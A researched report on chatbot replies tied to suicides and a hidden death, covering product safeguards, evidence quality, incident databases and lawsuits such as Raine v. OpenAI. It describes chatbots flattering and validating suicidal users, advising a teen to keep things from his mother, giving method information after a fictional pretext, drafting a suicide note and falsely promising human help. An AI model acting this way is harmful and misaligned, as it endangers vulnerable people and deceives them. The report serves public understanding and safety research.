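# Harmful chatbot replies about suicide and concealing a death, and how companies, courts and the public respond

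## What these incidents are and how they come to light

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever they receive. Their makers offer these three as general assistants. Other companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, for friendship, romance or role-play.

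*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 850 million weekly users in late 2025, that is more than a million people a week.

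A harmful output is a chatbot reply that encourages or assists serious harm to the user or someone else. An incident is a reported case that links a harmful output to a real event or user. Most well-known incidents concern suicide, while others involve people who asked a chatbot about a death they were hiding. Many still rest on allegations, meaning claims in a complaint, charge or news report that no court has yet tested.

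Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans free on 116 123 in the United Kingdom, at any hour.

### The parts of a chatbot product

Several components affect how a chatbot replies to a user's message. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sorts them into three layers: the model, the product around it, and the company's policies, which include human moderation. All three layers contain safeguards, meaning anything that should prevent or interrupt a harmful output.

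The model gets its general abilities from text, and further training shapes how it responds to users. Anthropic describes this further training as reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for replies that fit people's stated preferences and the company's own idea of how Claude should behave. This makes a caring answer to a suicidal message likely but does not guarantee one. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people tend to reward agreeable answers. As a result, the same kind of training can also lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and validate the user even when that is wrong or dangerous.

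The company then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's includes guidance on sensitive conversations. Outside developers who use the same model through a programming interface can write different instructions or none, so the model in another firm's app may behave quite differently from the chatbot of the same name.

A model doesn't retain anything between conversations, so the product supplies memory by storing material from earlier chats and feeding it back in. Memory can help a user keep track of progress, but Saltz and Leibowicz warn that it can also carry a delusion or an unhealthy attachment forward. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but alarming beside what the user wrote in an earlier chat. ChatGPT therefore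 now draws on a separate store of "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where it sees a serious safety concern.

Classifiers are separate models that read messages and score them for risk, such as signs of self-harm. When a classifier flags a conversation on Claude.ai, a banner with helplines appears. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI conceded that some replies were not blocked because a classifier underestimated how serious they were.

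Human review covers only a small part of what classifiers flag, and its scope has changed. In August 2025 OpenAI described such review only for users who seemed to be planning harm to others. It added alerts to parents of teenage users that autumn. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, a small trained team reads the conversation and may send the nominated contact a brief notice that includes none of the text. OpenAI tells the police when reviewers see an imminent and credible danger to other people, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Anthropic's suicide and self-harm protocol relies on detection, the helpline banner and internal procedures for warnings from users or third parties. It does not mention notifying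 relatives.

### Four kinds of reply

News reports tend to put rather different replies under one heading, and the difference matters for how much blame a chatbot's maker should bear.

In the most serious incidents, the chatbot endorses the harm or talks the user out of seeking help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, by their own or their families' account. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot frequently acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. When they disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases.

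A chatbot reply assists harm if it contains information that makes the harm easier, even if its tone is gentle and it includes a helpline number. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) recounts a test in which staff from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable adolescents and got detailed instructions from ChatGPT on drug use and eating disorders.

Sometimes a chatbot's only failure is that it doesn't point the user towards help. In one simulated conversation in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Gemini recast a teenage persona's suicidal wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, with no referral. Strictly speaking, such an omission is a failed safeguard, not a harmful output. A separate complaint, often made alongside it, is that nobody raised the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for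 teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a mother's published account of her 29-year-old daughter's chats. ChatGPT did not encourage the woman to take her own life, but it did not report the danger to anyone, which a human therapist would have had to do.

Finally, a chatbot may answer a question whose purpose the user has hidden. The same question can come from a novelist, a student or someone concealing a death, a problem raised by the murder case against the former American football player Darron Lee. Suicidal users also hide their purpose. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described using an innocent pretext to get past a chatbot's refusals. Whether the reply was a failure then depends largely on what the user had written earlier, which outsiders often cannot see.

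Researchers sometimes merge these categories as well. Mengesha and colleagues count conversations in which a chatbot will "encourage, or fail to discourage" suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a total on that basis does not show how often encouragement occurs.

### How a private conversation becomes public

Normally, only the user and the company can read the chat log, the stored record of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Even parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations. The public learns about a harmful reply only when somebody with access decides to show part of the log, or when somebody stages a conversation to publish it.

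Evidence of what a chatbot told a real person ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest: a full log, records that prosecutors obtain, passages in a lawsuit, and a relative's account in the press. Staged tests and company statistics are useful for other questions.

Full logs of these conversations are rare. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from volunteers and from the Human Line Project, a support group for people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally. They used a language model to label the messages and checked its labels against their own on a sample of 560. The model's labels matched the researchers' about as closely as the researchers' labels matched one another's. Journalists had already investigated and confirmed the real-life events for some participants. This is about as good as evidence of actual conversations gets. But only 69 of the users' messages expressed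 suicidal thoughts, and everyone in the sample had shown signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how common such exchanges are among ordinary users. Logs also leave out classifier scores and review decisions.

Prosecutors can take a chat log from a seized device or demand it from the company, which makes outright fabrication unlikely. But they want to show what the defendant knew and intended, so the public may learn what the defendant asked but not how the chatbot replied. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1488*, on the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, lists the subjects on which the accused allegedly consulted ChatGPT. It states that public reporting has not established whether ChatGPT gave him practical help.

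Lawsuits have the opposite bias. A complaint often quotes the chatbot's replies at length, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose them. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) draws on excerpts from complaints against OpenAI over the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48. In these excerpts, ChatGPT writes like a supportive friend or a wise therapist. Such excerpts are fair evidence of the chatbot's wording, but they give little indication of how typical the replies were, because the reader cannot tell how many times the chatbot also suggested a crisis line or what the user had said in earlier sessions.

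Relatives who find a conversation on a phone or laptop are often the first to speak publicly about it. They may give a newspaper only a few screenshots or a summary from memory, which leaves out chats that the user deleted or held under another account. On its own, this evidence shows that conversations took place and roughly what they were about. It becomes much stronger if the family later releases the chat log.

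In a staged test, the experimenter knows the prompts, the date and the model version, and others can repeat the exercise. The usual limitation is that it tests the model without the full product. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies with scripted conversations in September 2026, but it used a programming interface with no system prompt, which left out the companies' own instructions, banners and human reviewers. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* used the public interfaces, but a language model played the people in distress. Tests like these show what a system will do, but they cannot show that it did so to a particular person or that anyone came to harm.

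The company has nearly all the information that the other routes lack, including the whole log, the model version and the classifier's scores. Only the company can measure how often something happens, as OpenAI did with its 0.15% figure. Outsiders cannot check such figures, and the company decides what to count and what to release. Its statements are most credible when they go against its interests, as when OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

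A missing model version matters more than it may seem, because a quotation from "ChatGPT" in 2025 could come from any of three very different systems. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their estimates were about 40% until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October. Even with the model version known, no source is enough to determine why a person died, including a full chat log.

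### How incident databases collect and label cases

Two public collections supply most of the counts that appear in articles and policy papers. Both depend mainly on the press.

Volunteers submit mostly news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group the articles about one event under a single number. By spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so a fairly small group shapes what gets in. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" when facts are disputed, and they file later lawsuits under the original incident. A false or offensive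 chatbot reply counts only if it has a consequence, such as psychological injury or a user relying on the answer.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or irrelevant. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system picks by outlet ranking. All the models the OECD names for this work come from OpenAI, whose products appear in many of the chatbot stories. The OECD does not independently verify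 the articles.

In the OECD monitor's entry on the Lee case, *NFL Player Indicted for Murder After Consulting ChatGPT*, both the summary and the reason for the label are tagged "AI generated". The stated reason is that the chatbot's outputs were "used to potentially facilitate concealment or misdirection". A language model inferred this from press coverage of an untested charge, but because it appears under the OECD's name, readers could easily quote it as a finding.

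The other database also has an incident with wrong automatic labels. The human editor's description of Incident 1488, a double homicide, is careful and relies on a single Associated Press report. But the machine-assigned category is "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so a researcher who filtered by category would miss it. The machine-assigned timing is "Pre-deployment", although the accused allegedly used a product already on the market.

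Counting these incidents is harder still. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of a lawsuit or hearing can be recorded as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. In the AI Incident Database, they found 12 matches for the same year, including six individual cases and three staged tests. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* also groups a teenager's death and the campaigners' test under one heading.

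Rising totals also reflect growing use and changes in press interest. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which analyses the OECD data, therefore treats them as a record of media coverage. Measuring whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous requires dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues tried a similar calculation, using conversations instead of reported incidents. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about a third. The calculation applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot and takes its failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations, which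 probably inflates both totals. The fall in the share is more believable than the numbers, though the researchers' own uncertainty model gave only 59% weight to the combination of growing use and a falling rate of harm.

### What suicide-reporting guidelines ask

Both databases are built from press coverage, and there is evidence that some reporting of suicide leads to further deaths. For this reason, Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) asks journalists to leave out methods, avoid dramatic headlines and heavy coverage, avoid naming a single cause, and tell readers where to find help. A 2020 research summary linked coverage of celebrity suicides to a 13% rise in suicides over the following one to two months, and deaths by the same method rose 30% where reports had named it. Young people are especially susceptible. Stories of people who sought help and came through a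 crisis seem to have the opposite effect, although fewer studies support this.

The Canadian crisis line prefers the term "suicide exposure effects" to "contagion", which it considers stigmatising. 988.ca's *Media guidelines* cites a Canadian Psychiatric Association estimate that safe reporting can lead to 40 fewer deaths a year. RTHK's *Suicide reporting guidelines expanded for social media* (2026) reports that the University of Hong Kong's suicide research centre extended its recommendations to social media in September 2026.

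Guidelines on reporting suicide are hard to apply to chatbot cases. Samaritans advises against publishing suicide notes "or similar messages", and a person's last exchange with a chatbot can closely resemble one. Headlines that blame a chatbot for a death also name a single cause, which the guidelines discourage because suicide rarely has one. Journalists who follow the advice will leave out the passages readers would need to judge whether a reply gave usable information, so careful coverage often has to describe the kind of reply without quoting it.

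## Cases in which chatbots were said to encourage suicide

The earliest well-known example comes from October 2020, when Nabla, a health technology company in Paris, tested OpenAI's text model GPT-3 on a series of medical tasks. One tester played a patient who felt very bad and asked whether to end their life. The model replied, "I think you should." GPT-3 had not had the further training that teaches later models to answer carefully. Nabla published the exchange to show that the model was unfit for medical work.

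A Belgian man in his thirties was the first whose death attracted wide attention. The newspaper *La Libre* reported it in March 2023 and called him Pierre. For about six weeks he had discussed his fear of climate change with "Eliza", a character on the companion app Chai. Eliza's messages read like a jealous lover's, and when Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself for the planet, they did not dissuade him. His widow showed the newspaper the conversations and said that without the chatbot he would still be alive. Nearly all the public evidence comes from her account and the published excerpts.

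In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults when it called him a burden on society and ended its reply with "Please die." Google described the reply as nonsensical and a breach of its policies. The wording is not in doubt because Reddy made the whole conversation public. He had not mentioned suicide and came to no physical harm.

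In later cases, by contrast, the disputed replies are mostly warm, fit the conversation, and came after weeks or months of use. Much of the public evidence comes from nine deaths.

| Person and age | Died | Chatbot | Use before death | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | February 2024 | Character.AI | About 10 months | Complaint, press excerpts |
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29 | February 2025 | ChatGPT | Several months | Log that her mother gave to journalists |
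| Adam Raine, 16 | April 2025 | ChatGPT | About 7 months | Complaint, OpenAI's court answer, log that journalists have seen |
| Alice Carrier, 24 | July 2025 | ChatGPT | About 2 years | Complaint |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | July 2025 | ChatGPT | Well over a year | Complaint with a transcript of the last conversation |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | August 2025 | ChatGPT | At least several months | Complaint |
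| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | October 2025 | Gemini | About 2 months | Complaint, brief statement by Google |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | October 2025 | ChatGPT | Over 2½ years | Complaint, interview with his former partner |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | April 2026 | ChatGPT | About 3 years, the last 3 months on philosophy | Complaint, statements by his father and lawyers |

### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a schoolboy from Orlando, Florida, spent much of his last year talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She alleged that the character drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship and, after he mentioned suicide, asked whether he had a plan. In his last exchange with the character, he asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the character urged him to do so.

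Those last words are hard to interpret, because "home" could simply mean a reunion within the role-play. In other excerpts that *The New York Times* published, the character objected when Setzer wrote openly about killing himself. The reply that drew most attention followed a euphemism, so it is weaker evidence of deliberate-sounding encouragement than it appears in isolation. This doesn't clear the product of blame, since a person who knew his earlier messages would probably have understood what he meant.

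Garcia's suit became the model for later ones. A judge had let most of it proceed before another family filed the first such case against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

### Adam Raine: the parents' account

That family was Adam Raine's. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which his parents Matthew and Maria filed in San Francisco that August, quotes the chatbot at greater length than almost any other public document of this kind. Adam, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. He had a paid subscription and used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. By March 2025, his parents allege, he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that his father told Congress the "homework helper" had gradually become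 a confidant.

Adam began writing about his feelings in late 2024. When he mentioned feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, ChatGPT replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself and offered to talk more, but did not suggest seeing a professional. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied that there was no shame in such thoughts and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". A therapist might also tell a patient that these thoughts are common. Adam's parents object that ChatGPT stopped there, when a person he trusted might have pressed him to get help.

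Between 22 March and 4 April 2025, Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. After the first, it told him that he was not an idiot and that what he had done was a sign of vulnerability, not weakness. After the second, he wrote that he would do it one day, and ChatGPT promised not to try to talk him out of his feelings. In April, it responded to his plan for his own death almost as if it were appreciating a work of literature. The claim that the chatbot validated his plans is based on these replies.

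His parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods from January onwards, and that he died by a method it had explained. On one occasion it did not provide the information at first and offered crisis resources, but it supplied the information after Adam said he was building a character. The parents point out that ChatGPT had suggested shortly before that he might want the information for a piece of writing.

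The allegations about his family are the most specific. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side Adam let him see, whereas it had "seen it all". After the second attempt, it advised him on hiding an injury. He then tried to let his mother notice the injury, but she did not react. ChatGPT told him that his pain was invisible to the person who should have been paying attention, and added, "I see you." A few days later, after he had a difficult talk with her about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

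Near the end, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves. ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write a letter. In their last conversation, a few hours before his mother found him, ChatGPT answered a technical question about his preparations and acknowledged their purpose.

Parts of the complaint help OpenAI. Each time Adam wrote that he would kill himself that night, ChatGPT replied with what his parents call "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". After an overdose, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. In March it told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. The complaint also quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, long before he used any chatbot.

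### Adam Raine: OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Metz reported in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* that the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the conversations showed ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". They also wrote that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he started using it, and had said that people he trusted ignored his repeated requests for help in his last weeks.

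OpenAI also accused Adam of breaking the terms of use and disguising his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

Much of OpenAI's account is compatible with the complaint, though the two sides disagree about the significance of the facts they share. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line a hundred times and still, on other occasions, advise him not to confide in his mother. The parents accept that the chatbot made referrals and, according to The Independent, believe Adam simply bypassed the warnings. Both sides also say he had thought about suicide years earlier.

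The totals also need careful interpretation. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that *The Washington Post* found 74 warnings against suicide in data from Adam's account, which the family's lawyers had provided. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it includes suggestions to contact trusted people, so the two counts may not conflict. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but a simple count of the word would include every mention of the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. None of these totals shows whether ChatGPT gave a referral before, after or instead of the dangerous information, which matters far more than the number.

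OpenAI's claim that Adam disguised his intentions fits only part of the record and does not seem to explain ChatGPT's replies to his plainest messages. He did use a fictional pretext, but he also wrote repeatedly, without one, that he intended to die and had already tried. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied in the final exchange, "I know what you're asking." His parents also allege that OpenAI's classifiers had flagged hundreds of his messages.

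The argument that other people ignored him is weaker than the one about his history. It relies on what a distressed 16-year-old told a chatbot about his family and friends, and the log doesn't include their accounts. It also raises the question of why, if he was saying that nobody listened, ChatGPT advised him against telling his mother more.

The lawyers suing OpenAI have sometimes gone beyond their own complaint. Edelson told the press that OpenAI could not account for the last hours of Adam's life. Futurism quoted him as saying that ChatGPT gave Adam "a pep talk" and then offered to draft a suicide note. The complaint places that offer before the final exchange. One passage dates it to five days before Adam's death and another to the day before. The discrepancy does not change what the reply was, but a court would have to establish the order of events before deciding how much any one reply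 mattered.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the complaint had used "selective portions" of the conversations. The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, which limited the public's ability to check OpenAI's own selection. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The Independent noted that NBC News had reviewed the message log, so the complaint is not the only source for the quoted replies. The log also contains a lot that neither side has much reason to quote, including Adam's conversations with ChatGPT about politics, philosophy, girls and books. The Oman Observer described ChatGPT's literary analysis as eloquent.

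### Other deaths of ChatGPT users

The families of Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking filed two of the seven lawsuits described in Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). The complaints alleged that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-4o and limited its safety testing.

Shamblin had recently finished a master's degree in Texas and had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by lawyers for his parents, describes an hours-long final exchange. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT repeatedly asked whether it was time yet and offered him comforting ideas about what would follow his death. CNN took its headline from a reply that told him he was "just ready", and also reported that ChatGPT gave him a crisis line number late in the conversation. The complaint includes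 a transcript that shows each reply in context, so it is better evidence than isolated quotations, though only for his last night.

In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Enneking's mother alleges that ChatGPT agreed with him that suicide was the only way out and gave him practical information. It had also told him that if he described an imminent plan, the conversation would go to people who could involve the police. On the day he died, he spent hours supplying such details, and nobody came. His lawyers interpret this as a cry for help. OpenAI did review apparent threats to other people, so the lawyers overstate the point when they say it had no system of human review at all. If ChatGPT made the alleged promise, it was false for someone in Enneking's position by the company's own account. A false assurance that help is coming may be more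 dangerous than no assurance, because the person has less reason to call anyone else.

Austin Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, at first mainly to ask for silly stories. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes how their exchanges changed, drawing on his mother's 59-page complaint and an interview with his former partner, Megan Jones. On Valentine's Day 2024, Gordon told ChatGPT as an experiment that he loved it, and it replied that it appreciated him too. By 2025, after the release of GPT-4o, it answered the same message with "I love you too." Gordon and ChatGPT had nicknames for each other, and it called itself his "digital father". After he and Jones separated, it promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did.

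The before-and-after comparison is unusually clear evidence of growing intimacy, but such messages do not by themselves encourage suicide. In one of them, ChatGPT agreed with Gordon that getting back together with Jones was a bad idea for the time being, which a friend might also have told him. The allegation of encouragement rests on later replies, including one in which ChatGPT turned a favourite childhood book into a lullaby about his death.

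Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, began asking ChatGPT about computers and game consoles in 2023. A year later she was asking it what to do about suicidal thoughts. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters report, ChatGPT at first referred her to crisis lines or emergency services. As the conversations became more personal, her mother alleges, it criticised her partner and encouraged her to keep chatting. When it suggested a crisis line again, Carrier replied that they did not help. ChatGPT agreed, writing that crisis lines could "feel downright dangerous" and that she deserved "real, gentle support", according to 华侨网's *加拿大母亲控诉AI“害死”24岁女儿！ChatGPT被告上法庭* (2026), on a Chinese-language Canadian news site.

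ChatGPT's most widely quoted reply to Carrier reads differently in a short excerpt than in a longer one. The Straits Times quotes it as "Maybe this is just the end," which sounds like a verdict on her life. 华侨网 translates a longer passage, in which ChatGPT tells her that if someone had described to it so much pain, effort and loneliness, it might feel as she did, that perhaps this was the end. The longer version expresses empathy but ends by accepting her conclusion. That is closer to sycophancy than to a command, but it is still dangerous to write to a suicidal person, and Carrier died the next day.

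Carrier's mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. ChatGPT allegedly discouraged Carrier from seeking human help in her final hours, according to Ridder (2026) in *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death*. Global News' *‘My daughter is gone’* reported that Carrier's girlfriend was also consulting the chatbot during those days, and that it urged neither of them to get help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Carrier used was no longer available.

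That reply helps OpenAI less in the case of Mathias Habib, whose conversations took place in the spring of 2026, months after the company had changed how ChatGPT handles such messages. Habib, who lived in Rabieh, Lebanon, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. His family alleges that it kept the conversation going and wrote admiringly about the deaths of ancient philosophers. In April it allegedly helped him arrange for posts to appear after his death.

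His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that these conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. This answers in advance the kind of defence OpenAI used against the Raines. But the police's failure to find a cause does not show that the chatbot was one. Young people sometimes hide severe distress from everyone around them, and philosophical pessimism can be a symptom of it.

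### A delusion involving Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, who worked for his father's debt relief company in Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. He died on 2 October. Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) summarises the complaint his father filed in March 2026. The family alleges that Gemini's tone changed once he started using its voice feature. They say it called him "husband" and "king", adopted a persona he hadn't asked for, and wrote as though it could influence real-world events.

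By late September, Gavalas was allegedly carrying out missions to free the Gemini chatbot. On one, he went armed to a storage area near Miami's airport, where he expected to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came. Over the next few days, according to his father, Gemini presented death as a way for them to be together. Gavalas voiced doubts several times and worried about his family, and Gemini told him to leave them letters and videos.

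Google's response resembles OpenAI's. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. If that is right, the referrals did little for someone who believed he was married to Gemini. A message that briefly breaks character may have little effect when the next one resumes the story. All of these claims remain allegations, but a full chat log could largely confirm or refute them because they concern specific instructions on specific days.

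### A death without a lawsuit

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst who had left her job and was staying with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She used ChatGPT mostly as an assistant, for recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy, but she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. After Rottenberg died, her parents decided not to sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about the death instead and later gave NPR a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

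When she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and produced a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist, considering medication, listing emergency contacts and calling 988. It refused twice to write a suicide note, but the third time she asked, it wrote the note she left. Her parents knew she was depressed but not how severely, even though her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her human therapist did not know she was suicidal.

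Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of this would have come out in conversations with her daughter's friend, therapist or parents. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, criticized ChatGPT more narrowly, for responding to what Rottenberg asked for and not to the state she was in. Whiteside said it never explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist, or helped her find a way to do so. Reiley adds that, unlike a therapist, it did not assess the risk of an attempt.

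This case is stronger evidence about a conversation than any of the complaints, because no lawyer chose the excerpts and an outside expert has read the log. It also shows the least encouragement. Apart from the note, most of the quoted replies are advice a cautious company would want its chatbot to give. The case probably differs from the complaints both because complaints leave out similar advice, as OpenAI argues in Raine, and because families are more likely to sue when the replies are worse.

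### What the cases have in common

Long use is the most obvious shared feature, though its length varied widely. Gavalas used Gemini for two months, while Gordon had been using ChatGPT for over two and a half years. Most began with practical tasks such as homework, code or writing and later moved on to personal matters, so several were not looking for a companion or a therapist when they started. The main exceptions are Setzer, who used a product meant for role-play, and Rottenberg, who set up a chatbot as her therapist.

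Chatbots validated users in nearly every case, but some forms of validation deserve more blame than others. Telling Rottenberg that she was brave to mention her thoughts is ordinary supportive language. Agreeing with Carrier that crisis lines feel dangerous removes a source of help. Chatbots accepted death itself in replies to Raine and, allegedly, Shamblin in their last hours.

It is harder to establish that the chatbots isolated people. Raine's complaint quotes direct advice to keep things from his mother, and Carrier's describes criticism of her partner, but Rottenberg's log contains advice to contact a therapist and friends. If the chatbot isolated Rottenberg, it did so by being easier to talk to. Gordon's former partner remembered him putting his phone face down when they were together, which does not suggest that he had withdrawn from everyone, at least while they were a couple.

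Some of the similarity between these cases comes from how the lawyers describe them. Tech Justice Law has taken part in the Setzer, Raine, Shamblin, Enneking and Habib cases, and its pages on Shamblin and Enneking describe GPT-4o's design in almost identical sentences. Both pages also mention Hannah, a plaintiff in another suit. Product liability claims need a common defect, so a firm with several clients has good reason to describe each death as part of one pattern. The quotations from the chat logs are more independent evidence of that pattern than the lawyers' descriptions.

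The chatbots usually did suggest help at some point, though this gets less attention. The parents' own complaint records it in Raine's case, Reuters reports it in Carrier's, and the log shows it in Rottenberg's, while Google claims it happened in Gavalas's. Often the user rejected or ignored the suggestion and the conversation went on, so a missing crisis number is rarely the whole failure. Oman Observer quotes Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who studies their responses to suicidal thoughts, as calling chatbots a potentially "incredible resource for kids" but "really stupid" at recognising when to pass a case to someone with more expertise.

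The differences between these cases matter as much as the similarities. Gavalas appears to have lost touch with reality, while Raine and Rottenberg described their condition lucidly. Raine, Shamblin and Enneking allegedly received practical information, but the central complaint in Habib's case is that a philosophical conversation changed his view of life. Blocking information about methods would not help in a case like that.

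Most of these people used ChatGPT, but that is only weak evidence that it is more dangerous than Claude, Grok or Meta AI. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, a few law firms brought many of the suits, and a widely reported case prompts other families to look through a relative's chats. The Raines found Adam's conversations only because they searched his devices.

### Why a chat log cannot establish the cause

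Edelson has promised to show a jury that "Adam would be alive today" if not for OpenAI's decisions, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). OpenAI claims that the full chat history shows the reverse. Both claims are about what would have happened with different replies or no chatbot, which a chat log doesn't record.

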